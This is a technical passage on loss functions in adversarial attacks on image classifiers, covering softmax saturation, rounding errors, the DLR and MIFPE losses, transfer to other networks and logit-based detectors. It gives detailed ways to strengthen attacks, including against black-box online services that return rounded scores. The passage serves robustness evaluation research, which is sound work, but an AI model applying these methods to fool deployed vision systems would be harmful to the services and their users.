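Here the weights add up to $1-p_t$. At the start $p_t$ is usually close to 0, so the gradient has its full size even if the classifier is extremely confident in the true class. The gradient vanishes only as $p_t$ approaches 1, when the attack has already succeeded. Saturation therefore only limits how far a targeted attack can raise the target's logit. It hinders an untargeted attack before the attack succeeds, which can make a weak model look robust.

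Ozbulak and colleagues described the targeted case in 2020 by dividing the attack's path into three regions:

| Region | Highest softmax probability | What the attack's direction approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in another class $r$ | At least 0.9, for $r$ | $\nabla Z_t-\nabla Z_r$ |
| Uncertain | Below 0.9 | A sum of such differences, with weights adding up to less than 1 |
| Confident in the target | At least 0.9, for $t$ | Zero |

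The 0.9 cut-off is a convention. The weights still add up to 0.1 at a target probability of 0.9, and to 0.01 at 0.99, so the gradient fades gradually. When Ozbulak and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with a fixed multiplier, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrank as the attack went on.

They also use the first region to explain why cross-entropy changes the label quickly, since it raises the target's logit and lowers the current class's at the same time. This explains well why cross-entropy beats raising the target's logit alone. But a margin loss has the same gradient in this region, so the theorem can't explain why cross-entropy also needed fewer steps than the Carlini–Wagner loss in their equal-perturbation test.

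### Why taking the sign isn't always enough

BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. If the gradient at two pixels is $3\times10^{-9}$ and $-5\times10^{-9}$, the signs are +1 and −1, and both pixels change by a full step. Shrinking the gradient a billionfold makes no difference unless the values become too small for the computer to store and round to 0. Their signs are then also 0, and neither pixel changes.

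With 32-bit numbers, that happens when the log-odds of the true class pass roughly 88, because $e^{-88}$ is about $6\times10^{-39}$, below the normal range of the format. It can happen at somewhat lower log-odds because the backward pass multiplies these numbers by other small numbers on the way to the pixels. Ozbulak and colleagues put the limit for 32-bit numbers at $10^{-8}$, which is far too high because it reflects the precision near 1 rather than near 0.

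Defensive distillation, a defence from 2015, is an early example. It trains a network with its logits $Z$ divided by a "temperature" $T$ before the softmax, then removes the division when the network is in use. Training gives $Z/T$ a normal size, so $Z$ becomes about $T$ times larger than usual. With $T=100$, the softmax probabilities of nearly every image round to 1 and 0. Attacks that relied on those probabilities mostly failed, and the network looked robust until Carlini and Wagner attacked its logits.

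Even the targeted L-BFGS attack failed on distilled networks, although by the formula above it should start with a full-sized gradient. This is probably because the program computed $p_t$ first and then took its logarithm. If $p_t$ has rounded to 0, the logarithm is infinite and the gradient is undefined. Many programs prevent this by raising any probability below, say, $10^{-7}$ to that value, but the loss is then constant below that threshold, so its gradient is exactly 0. Computing $-\log p_t$ directly from the logits, as $-Z_t+\log\sum_j e^{Z_j}$, avoids both problems and works for any $p_t$. Two programs that both minimise cross-entropy can therefore behave very differently on the same network.

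### Dividing the logits by a constant

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that the scale of the logits alone can determine whether PGD works. They took a ResNet-18 that Atzmon and colleagues had trained for CIFAR-10 with a method called neural level sets, and divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits made it work much better.

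They also ran PGD on the original logits with three losses and three step sizes, using 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives robust accuracy over the whole test set, where clean accuracy is 81.30%.

| Loss | Step of ε/10 | Step of ε/4 | Step of 2ε |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% |
| Margin loss | 40.37% | 40.28% | 42.30% |
| DLR (explained below) | 57.45% | 51.99% | 44.62% |

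With cross-entropy, making the steps 20 times larger didn't change the result by a single image, as we would expect if the attack never moved most images. Identical results at very different step sizes are a useful warning sign. Square, a black-box attack, lowered robust accuracy to 47.99%, easily beating the white-box attack here.

Dividing the logits works, but it requires choosing a divisor, and a very large one causes a different problem. The table shows the weights in the untargeted gradient for the cat photograph at four scales.

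| Logits for cat, dog and ship | Weight on dog | Weight on ship | Dog's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100, 60, 20 | $4\times10^{-18}$ | $2\times10^{-35}$ | 100% |
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 88% |
| 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 73% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 55% |

As the logits shrink, the softmax probabilities become more equal, and the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes at once (999 of them in a 1,000-class model) instead of the nearest one. If the logits are scaled up far enough, cross-entropy pushes only towards the nearest wrong class, as a margin loss does, provided the numbers don't round to zero.

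### The DLR loss

Croce and Hein wanted a loss that doesn't depend on the scale, so that nobody has to choose a divisor. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, is

$$\text{DLR}=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}Z_i-Z_y}{Z_{\pi_1}-Z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $Z_{\pi_1}$ and $Z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat photograph it is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. It is still −0.5 if we add 1,000 to every logit or multiply them all by 1,000. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive when it is wrong. The divisor uses the third-highest logit because with the second-highest the ratio would be −1 for every correctly classified image, and a constant has no gradient. This also means that DLR needs at least three classes.

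For an attack aimed at class $t$, they use

$$\frac{Z_t-Z_y}{Z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12(Z_{\pi_3}+Z_{\pi_4})}$$

which needs at least four. This is the loss behind APGD-T in AutoAttack.

For the cat photograph, the derivative of the DLR loss is 0.25 for the dog logit and −0.125 for both cat and ship. Because of the divisor, lowering "ship" raises the loss as much as lowering "cat", although lowering "ship" does nothing to fool the classifier. If dog and ship were tied, the derivative for cat would be exactly 0, and the gradient would not push the true class down at all. This may be why DLR did worse than the plain margin loss on the neural-level-sets network and depended so much on the step size.

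Croce and Hein ran APGD with all three losses on 43 models defended against $L_\infty$ attacks. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. These averages make cross-entropy look generally worse, but three models account for about three quarters of its gap to the margin loss:

- A CIFAR-10 network trained with a replacement for cross-entropy kept 85.58% under cross-entropy and less than 0.2% under the margin loss.
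- The neural-level-sets network kept 78.94% and about 40%.
- One MNIST defence kept 23.83% and 0%.

On the other 40 models the average gap was only about 1.2 points. Someone who tests ordinary adversarially trained networks may see hardly any difference between the losses, and then get a badly wrong result on another defence.

DLR was more reliable than the margin loss in this test. Croce and Hein compared the best result with each loss and found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better. DLR's advantage likely comes from its divisor changing the gradient's direction, which apparently helps on some defences and hurts on others. Insensitivity to scale is probably not the reason, because these attacks use only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying a margin loss by 1,000 doesn't change that sign. Scale does matter for an attack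 like Carlini–Wagner, which weighs the loss against the size of the change, but its search for $c$ can compensate.

On nine defences that add randomness to the model, APGD with cross-entropy always beat APGD with DLR, in one case reducing accuracy to 7.19% rather than 12.63%. Croce and Hein point out that raising the cross-entropy lowers the probability of the true class as far as possible. This helps when the model's prediction varies from run to run, because an image just across the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run.

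### Letting each image set its own scale

In 2023 Yu and Xu proposed a loss called MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It keeps cross-entropy but first divides the logits by the gap between the two highest:

$$L(Z,y)=J\!\left(\frac{T\,Z}{Z_{\pi_1}-Z_{\pi_2}},\,y\right),\qquad T=1$$

The program treats the gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. The cat photograph has a gap of 2, so its logits become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, as in the third row of the earlier table. The version with logits of 100, 60 and 20 has a gap of 40 and ends up with the same values. The divisor changes with each image and step, so nobody needs to choose it in advance.

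Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed $T=1$ with a value that they recompute at every step. They assume that rounding adds an error of up to a fixed size, $2^{-23}$ for 32-bit numbers. The relative error is then smallest when the gradient is largest. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, the gradient's main term is proportional to

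$$g(T)=\frac{T}{Z_{\pi_1}-Z_{\pi_2}}\,(1-p_{\pi_1})$$

where $p_{\pi_1}$ is the top probability after rescaling. A small $T$ makes the first factor small, and a large $T$ makes the second factor small, so there is a best value in between. They call it $t^*$ and the resulting loss T-MIFPE. There is a separate formula for each of the other three situations, namely untargeted attacks after success and targeted attacks before and after success.

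For the cat photograph, $t^*$ is about 1.15. But $g$ is only about 1% larger there than at $T=1$, so we shouldn't expect T-MIFPE to do much better than MIFPE.

### A comparison with 100 steps

Yu and colleagues tested these losses on 30 defended models. Every attack was PGD with momentum, run for 100 steps, and kept the best image it found. The step size fell smoothly from twice the budget to nearly zero. The table shows robust accuracy on five CIFAR-10 networks with an $L_\infty$ budget of about 8/255. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The AutoAttack column comes from a public leaderboard and reflects at least 4,900 steps per image.

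| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | GAMA | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 79.69% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.38% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 48.07% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.30% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
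| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.71% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

On the neural-level-sets network, changing the loss from cross-entropy to a logit margin halves robust accuracy. The results in the other rows are much closer, and cross-entropy beats the plain margin loss on three of the five. Across all 30 models, cross-entropy beats it on 12, including all five MNIST networks. One plausible reason is that the margin loss pushes towards only one rival class at a time, while cross-entropy pushes towards several. If the margin loss's chosen class is unreachable within the budget, the attack may get stuck or keep switching between rivals.

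GAMA is the most direct test of a loss built from probabilities. It uses the difference between two softmax probabilities where the margin loss uses the difference between two logits, plus a term that pushes the output away from the output for the clean image. It beat the margin loss on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks in the $L_\infty$ test. The exception was the neural-level-sets network, where it failed as badly as cross-entropy. So a probability-based loss isn't weaker in general. It is often slightly stronger, and it collapses when the model saturates. (The extra term means that this isn't a pure comparison of probabilities and logits.)

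T-MIFPE improves on MIFPE only slightly, as the 1% figure suggests. The largest gain is 0.19 points, on the MMA network, and on both ImageNet models T-MIFPE did slightly worse. Yu and colleagues write that T-MIFPE beats cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and GAMA on every model, but in their results the margin loss was ahead by 0.05 points, or five images, on the neural-level-sets network, and GAMA was ahead on both ImageNet networks and two of the three CIFAR-100 networks.

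DLR did not beat the margin loss on any of the 30 models. Croce and Hein had found DLR more reliable, but this test does not include the networks on which the margin loss did worst in theirs. Which logit-based loss looks best depends on the defences tested.

The results also cast some doubt on Yu and colleagues' claim that floating-point errors make cross-entropy weak. The claim must be right for the neural-level-sets network. But on a network that gives the true class a probability of 0.867, their assumed error of $2^{-23}$ is only about a millionth of the gradient's total weight, which can hardly explain a gain of 2 points on TRADES. Rescaling also changes how the attack divides its effort between rival classes. Far from the boundary, MIFPE shrinks the logits, which spreads the effort. Close to the boundary, where the gap is tiny, it enlarges them, which concentrates the effort on the nearest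 rival. I think this is the more likely cause of the gains on ordinary models. Running plain cross-entropy with 64-bit numbers would settle the question, because it removes most of the rounding error without changing how the effort is divided between classes.

The problem is different on the MMA network, where all six losses leave robust accuracy at 47% or more, while AutoAttack lowers it to below 40%. Croce and Hein's results on a smaller MMA network suggest why. Untargeted DLR left robust accuracy at 50.26% on that network, while targeting nine wrong classes in turn left it at 41.74%. For this kind of model, the choice of loss matters much less than trying each target class separately.

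The difference in loss may also not fully explain AttackBench's very large ImageNet gap between two versions of APGD. On Yu and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50, cross-entropy and DLR differed by less than a point (32.16% and 32.80%).

### Does the 2026 fix to softmax help attacks?

The corrected softmax code that Barron and colleagues published in October 2026 also fixes an error in the cross-entropy gradient. This error appears long before the whole gradient vanishes.

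The code first computes the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which is $p_y-1$ for the true class and $p_i$ for every other class. In exact arithmetic these add up to 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p_y$ rounds to 1 once the log-odds pass about 16.6, so the derivative for the true class becomes exactly 0. The other derivatives are tiny but stay nonzero up to log-odds of about 88. For the logits 9, −9 and −9, the standard code gives 0 for the first class and about $1.5\times10^{-8}$ for each of the others. The corrected code adds up the other derivatives and reverses the sign, which gives $-3\times10^{-8}$ for the first class.

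Their experiments are about training networks. On one arithmetic task, test accuracy with the standard code fell from 61% to 23% after the log-odds reached 16.6, while with the corrected code it kept rising to 85%. Accuracy fell because the optimiser rescales small gradients, so a faulty gradient of $10^{-8}$ could still cause a large step.

PGD also rescales small gradients, by taking the sign, so the same error should affect untargeted attacks with cross-entropy. Between log-odds of 16.6 and 88, the computed gradient includes the wrong classes' logits but omits the true class's. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradients are (1, 2) for the nearest rival's logit and (4, 1) for the true class's. The right direction is the difference, (−3, 1), so PGD should lower the first pixel and raise the second. A step of size 1 would then cut the true class's lead over the rival by 4. With the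 standard code, PGD uses only (1, 2) and raises both pixels. The rival's logit rises by 3 but the true class's rises by 5, so the lead grows by 2.

A check for zero gradients would miss this, because the gradient isn't zero. It is just wrong.

APGD has an additional problem in this range because the standard code also rounds the loss itself to 0 when the log-odds exceed 16.6. APGD halves its step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. While the loss stays at 0, no step counts as an improvement, so APGD keeps shrinking its steps and returning to the starting image. With the corrected code, the loss would be about $e^{-m}$ for log-odds of $m$, and APGD could detect an increase.

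The correction should therefore help cross-entropy attacks on very confident models, but only up to log-odds of about 88. Beyond that, the remaining derivatives vanish as well, and the correction can't restore them. The neural-level-sets network seems to be past that limit, since nearly all of its gradient entries were zero, so an attacker would still have to rescale the logits or use a margin loss. The correction might help more on networks that compute their outputs in bfloat16, where the error begins at log-odds of 5.5, a confidence of only 99.6%. Targeted attacks don't need the correction until they have succeeded, and losses computed directly from logits don't need it at all.

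### Applying softmax twice by mistake

Some models end with a softmax layer and return probabilities, but many cross-entropy functions expect logits and apply softmax themselves. If an experimenter combines the two, the program applies softmax twice and the attack optimises the wrong loss. The mistake is easy to miss because the program still runs normally and the loss moves in the right direction.

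The table shows the direction in which a targeted attack pushes each logit of the cat photograph when its target is "ship".

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax applied once | −0.867 | −0.117 | +0.984 |
| Softmax applied twice | −0.046 | +0.026 | +0.020 |

With one softmax, the attack raises the "ship" logit and lowers the other two. With two, the gradient is about 20 to 50 times weaker, and the attack raises "dog" more than "ship". This happens because the second softmax receives probabilities as input, and a small rise in the dog logit takes more probability away from "cat" than an equal rise in the ship logit does. The experimenter may find that a targeted attack keeps producing the nearest wrong class and conclude that the model resists targeted attacks.

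Untargeted attacks are affected less. For the same photograph, applying softmax twice makes the push about 40% weaker but hardly changes the balance between dog and ship, so an attack that uses only the sign would take almost the same step. But when the classifier is very confident, the first softmax has already rounded its output, and rescaling the input to the second can't recover the lost information. Margin losses and DLR, if computed from probabilities, likewise have all the saturation problems they were designed to avoid.

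The easiest way to detect this mistake is to add up the model's outputs for each of a few images. If they always sum to 1, they are almost certainly probabilities. The loss can also reveal the mistake. The second softmax receives numbers between 0 and 1, so with ten classes it can't return a probability above $e/(e+9)$, or about 0.23. The loss ranges from 1.46, when the classifier is certain of the right answer, to 2.46, when it is certain of a wrong one. A cross-entropy near 1.46 on a confident, correctly classified image is therefore a strong hint.

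### When the attacker sees only rounded probabilities

An attacker without access to the network's weights may see only the probabilities that an online service returns. If these are exact, the attacker can use $\log(p_i/p_j)=Z_i-Z_j$ to recover every difference between logits, which is enough to compute a margin loss.

Rounding removes this information, most of all from confident predictions. Assuming the service prints four decimals, the table shows how far the log-odds must fall before the printed confidence drops by 0.0001.

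| Confidence | Change in log-odds needed |
|---:|---:|
| 0.8670 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9900 | 0.01 |
| 0.9999 | 0.7 |

Many black-box attacks estimate a gradient by changing the image very slightly and comparing the outputs. At a confidence of 0.867 the comparison still works, but at 0.9999 it nearly always shows no change. If the image starts with log-odds of 12, the service reports 1.0000 for the true class and 0.0000 for the rest, and the attacker has to bring the log-odds down to 9.9 before any reported probability changes. Until then, a random search gets the same output for good and bad changes. A targeted attack is harder still, because the target may be the last class whose probability rises above 0.0000.

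A low success rate for such an attack may therefore be due more to the rounding than to the model's robustness. The attacker can get around the rounding with an attack that uses only the label and starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong, or by making adversarial examples on another network and submitting them. An evaluation that limits the attacker to rounded scores should include at least one of these attacks.

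If the attacker has the weights, the loss shouldn't include the rounding. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero, and an attack that differentiates through it will fail on any model. The experimenter should run the attack on the logits and use the rounded output only to check the final answer.

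## Does a higher logit mean a stronger attack?

Logits keep rising after softmax confidence has reached 1, so they seem a better guide to how strong an adversarial example is. But papers use "strong" for at least four different things:

- The image also fools networks other than the one the attacker used to make it (the source network).
- The image still works against a defence, such as JPEG compression or adversarial training.
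- A detector doesn't notice the image.
- The image lies far past the source network's decision boundary, so a small disturbance won't restore the right label.

An attack can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) made untargeted adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 and tested them on other networks. The table gives the share of 1,000 images that each network misclassified. MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum, and GRA is another iterative attack.

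| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

BIM was twice as successful as FGSM on the source network but clearly worse on VGG-16. FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by the full 16/255, while BIM, with ten steps of 1.6/255, reaches the limit only where all ten steps go the same way. Some of FGSM's advantage may therefore come from larger changes. (The first three attacks got almost the same result on the adversarially trained network, so most of those errors are probably ones it makes without an attack.)

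An image's distance past the boundary also depends on the gradient, so a high logit doesn't necessarily mean the image is far past it. By the earlier linear estimate, an image with margin $m$ and gradient $g$ is roughly $m/\|g\|_2$ from the boundary in $L_2$. A margin of 40 with a gradient of length 80 gives a distance of 0.5, while a margin of only 10 with a gradient of length 10 gives a distance of 1.

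### The 2018 transfer experiment

In the paper with the two softmax lemmas, Ozbulak and colleagues measured attack strength by transfer. They took 2,500 ImageNet validation images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. On each network they ran two attacks for 500 steps each, one that raised the logit of a single wrong class and one that raised the logits of two wrong classes together. After every step they recorded the highest logit, its softmax confidence and whether the image fooled the other two networks.

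The main plots cover about 2,000 images made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50. As the attacks went on, the share of images that fooled ResNet-50 rose from 0% to 100%. Confidence on VGG-16 jumped to 1 almost immediately and stayed there in the single-class attack, but stayed near 0.6 throughout the two-class attack. Someone looking only at confidence could not have told which images transferred. Results were similar for the other pairs of networks.

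This is good evidence against softmax confidence as a measure of transfer, but much weaker evidence for logits. As with the "radio" images, Ozbulak and colleagues didn't limit how much the image could change. With every step, the logit rose and the image usually moved further from the original. The larger changes alone could explain the transfer, and in this experiment the number of steps would have predicted transfer about as well as the logit did.

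The 100% also follows from how they chose the images. They removed every image that had not transferred after 500 steps, which was 200 to 500 of the 2,500 for each pair of networks, explaining that the optimisation can get stuck on such images. But this would also have removed any image that reached a very high logit without ever fooling the second network, and such images are the best evidence against using logits.

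A better test would check whether, among images at the same step and with the same size of change, those with higher logits transfer more often. Ozbulak and colleagues themselves say that logits aren't enough, because when an attack raises the logits of several classes, the images still transfer even though their top logit is much lower.

### Raising κ

Carlini and Wagner tested whether a larger logit margin helps transfer. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, made adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. As they raised the margin $\kappa$ from 0 to 20, the transfer rate rose roughly linearly to nearly 100%, and then stayed there. When the second network used defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa=40$. A margin large enough for one target network may therefore be too small for another.

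This experiment doesn't hold the size of the change constant either. The attack looks for the smallest change that reaches the required margin, and a larger margin needs a larger change. Suppose the true class leads the target by 10, and the margin rises in proportion to the change. The attack then has to raise the margin by 10 when $\kappa=0$ and by 30 when $\kappa=20$, which takes three times the change. The experiment shows that raising $\kappa$ can improve transfer, but not how much of the gain comes from the larger margin and how much from the larger change.

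### Logit losses at a fixed budget

In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-like images with a fixed $L_\infty$ budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. They compared cross-entropy with the negative of the target's logit, $-Z_t$. Minimising $-Z_t$ raises the target's logit without limit. The table shows how often another network predicted the target class after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

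| Source and tested network | Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| | Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Cross-entropy | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| | Logit | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| | Logit | 3.3% | 8.7% | 11.2% |

Each step moved a pixel value by 2, so a value could reach the limit after eight steps. The $L_2$ length can still vary within the limit, but the rise from 29.3% to 72.5% after step 20 must come mostly from a better pattern of changes. The extra steps helped cross-entropy much less because of saturation. Optimising well beyond full confidence therefore helps targeted attacks transfer.

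The logit itself may not cause the transfer. All of these attacks also resized and padded the image at random before computing each gradient. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted transfer was poor without this step, even though an attack that skips it optimises the source network's logit more directly and should reach a high value at least as easily. Random resizing presumably helps because it favours patterns that don't depend on the details of one network. With no limit on how much the image could change, the attacks produced patterns that people could partly recognise as the target class.

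The logit loss's advantage also depends on the attacker's goal. On 100 images submitted to Google's Cloud Vision service, targeted attacks succeeded 18 times with the logit loss and 7 times with cross-entropy, while untargeted attacks succeeded 51 times with each. The two losses also performed almost equally when the attackers combined several source networks and tested on a network of a similar design, with success rates of 88.1% and 87.7% after 100 steps.

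Which attack does better can also depend on the perturbation limit. Zhao and colleagues compared the logit loss with TTP, which trains a separate image generator for each target class. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, TTP had a higher success rate than the logit loss at a limit of 16 (79.6% against 75.9%) but a lower one at a limit of 8 (37.5% against 44.5%).

### Is it the logit or the margin?

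Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) argued in *Logit Margin Matters* that the important quantity is the margin, the target logit's lead over the logits of other classes. They tracked the logits of 50 images during attacks on a ResNet-50. With cross-entropy loss, the margin rose quickly and levelled off, then all the leading logits fell together. With the logit loss, the target's logit and its margin kept rising, but so did the logits of other classes.

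They then kept cross-entropy and divided all the logits by a constant $T$, which delays saturation. The table gives targeted transfer after 300 steps at the same budget.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy, $T=0.5$ | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=1$ | 42.7% | 0.6% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=2$ | 67.7% | 1.8% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=5$ | 77.8% | 6.9% |
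| Cross-entropy, $T=10$ | 77.0% | 9.7% |
| Cross-entropy, $T=20$ | 74.3% | 11.1% |
| Logit | 71.8% | 11.6% |

As $T$ grows, the results approach those of the logit loss. Dividing the logits by a large $T$ makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the direction of the cross-entropy attack, $\nabla Z_t-\sum_i p_i\nabla Z_i$, approaches $\nabla Z_t$ minus the average gradient over all classes. Weng and colleagues argue that this average is close to zero, which leaves only $\nabla Z_t$, the direction of the logit loss attack.

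With ResNet-50 as the source, $T=5$ beat the logit loss by 6 points, although the logit loss directly maximises the target's logit. That fits the idea that lowering the other classes' logits also matters. But the margin does not seem to be all that matters. The Carlini–Wagner loss maximises the margin over the closest other class, yet in tests by Zhao and colleagues, the plain logit loss did far better at every $\kappa$ they tried.

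In those tests, raising $\kappa$ at a fixed budget helped at first and then hurt. Removing the cap on the margin worked about as well as a good $\kappa$. The drop at high $\kappa$ is hard to explain, because an attack never reaches a very high $\kappa$, so it should behave as if there were no cap.

Weng and colleagues also tried an "angle" loss, which ignores the size of the logits. A network computes each logit from a list of features and a list of weights for the class. The angle loss turns the image's features towards the target class's weights but doesn't reward making the features larger. It succeeded 77.2% of the time from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, more often than the logit loss, but only 0.5% of the time from VGG-16 to ResNet-50. Neither the top logit nor the margin predicts transfer for every source network. The follow-up paper *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack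 via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) acknowledges that the best rescaling has to be chosen again for each new source.

The choice of target class can change the ranking as well. Both teams varied how highly the source network ranked the target on the original image:

| Rank of the target | Cross-entropy, Zhao | Cross-entropy, Weng | Logit, Zhao | Logit, Weng |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 77.4% | 83.8% | 83.7% |
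| 10th | 76.7% | 58.6% | 81.3% | 83.2% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 23.7% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 7.0% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

Zhao and colleagues found that cross-entropy works better than the logit loss when the classifier already ranks the target second, but much worse when the target is unlikely. Weng and colleagues didn't reproduce the first finding. Their logit results match the earlier ones almost exactly, but their cross-entropy results are far lower. Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy figures look more reliable, because both teams measured about 43% with the targets that came with the dataset. That agrees with Zhao and colleagues' 43.1% for a mid-ranked target but not with Weng and colleagues' 23.7%.

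### Transformers and defended networks

Most of these tests used convolutional networks, and high logits on such a network help much less against transformers. In *Everywhere Attack* (2025), the logit attack's targeted success on three transformer-based models averaged between 0.6% and 2.8%. The paper's own attack raised this to between 1.0% and 7.7%. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) found very low success on the transformers ViT and Swin for the logit loss and for Weng and colleagues' method when the source model was a ResNet-50.

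Adversarially trained networks resist these images even more. Weng and colleagues combined their losses with an attack that renders the image onto three-dimensional objects. With a ResNet-50 as the source and $T=5$, the combined attack made an ordinary Inception-v3 network predict the target class 68.1% of the time, but an adversarially trained version only 0.6%.

Two papers from 2026 address the problems in the 2018 experiment more directly. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* varied the number of attack steps and concluded that stronger over-optimisation on the source network doesn't improve transfer by itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests untargeted attacks at 4/255 and targeted ones at 16/255 to keep large changes and easy goals from inflating transfer rates. It also tests targeted attacks at 4/255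 as a deliberately overstrict check.

### A detector for very high logits

A very high logit can also give an attack away. In their 2019 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues proposed flagging any image whose top logit is higher than genuine images of that class produce. For each class, they collected the logits of correctly classified training images and found the values below which 25% and 75% of them lie, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$. The threshold is

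$$T_c=Q_3+k\,(Q_3-Q_1)$$

where $Q_3-Q_1$ is the interquartile range and $k$ sets how cautious the detector is. The method needs one pass over the training data and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The table shows how many genuine images it flagged by mistake.

| Dataset and network | False alarms, $k=1.5$ | False alarms, $k=3$ | Smallest $k$ with none | "Space covered" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
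| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.1% | 0% | 2.2 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 1.7% | 0.07% | 4.9 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 4.6 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 0.009% | 3.9 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 1.2% | 0.07% | 4.9 | 89% |

The false-alarm rates are very low at $k=3$. The last column uses the smallest $k$ that flagged no genuine image in either the training or the test set, so zero false alarms was guaranteed on these images. The rate on similar new images should also be tiny.

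To get the "space covered", they made 500 adversarial examples per class with BIM and Carlini–Wagner (for ten classes in the case of ImageNet) and kept only the highest logit for each class, $L_c$. The figure is the average over the $M$ classes of the part of the logit range above the threshold:

$$D=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c=1}^{M}\frac{L_c-T_c}{L_c}$$

The space covered depends only on the threshold and the highest adversarial logit, so it isn't a detection rate, although the paper describes it as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. Suppose the threshold for a class is 20 and the highest of 500 adversarial logits is 100. The space covered is 80%, but the detector catches only one image in 500 if the other 499 have logits of 15, and all 500 if the others have logits of 90. Running the attack until the highest logit reaches 200 would raise the space covered to 90% without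 any change to the detector.

The rise from 26% to 89% therefore shows that attacks on the ImageNet networks can push logits much further above the genuine range. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that the detector catches more attacks on larger images, but the rise doesn't show this. The detection rate would be the share of adversarial images above the threshold, measured for attacks with stated budgets and stopping rules.

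Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the detector can cap the logits. They propose the detector as a first check that takes little computation, to be run before a more complex defence. On their ResNet-50, a capped attack can still reach very high confidence, because logits for genuine images go up to about 52 and a lead of 25 is enough for the confidence to round to 1. The attacker may also be able to keep a large margin by lowering the other classes' logits. Logits of 30 and −10 have the same margin as 60 and 20, but only the 60 would exceed a threshold of 50.

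A cap could still reduce transfer if an attack needs hundreds of steps to transfer to a chosen class and its logits rise at every step, because the attack would have to stop at the threshold. Such an image is strong in the first sense and weak in the third for the same reason.

### Which losses are easiest to detect from the pixels?

A detector can also look at the image instead of the logits. In 2020, Ozbulak and colleagues made 50,000 adversarial ImageNet images with each of the four losses from their speed comparison, all on a ResNet-50, and trained several networks to tell them from genuine images. These are the shares that three of the networks labelled correctly when they trained on all four kinds together:

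| Images | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy (CE) | 53% | 83% | 93% |
| Sign of its gradient (CE-sign) | 76% | 97% | 99% |
| Target's logit (Logit) | 71% | 95% | 99% |
| Two logits, as in Carlini–Wagner (M-logit) | 52% | 84% | 94% |
| Genuine | 81% | 94% | 99% |

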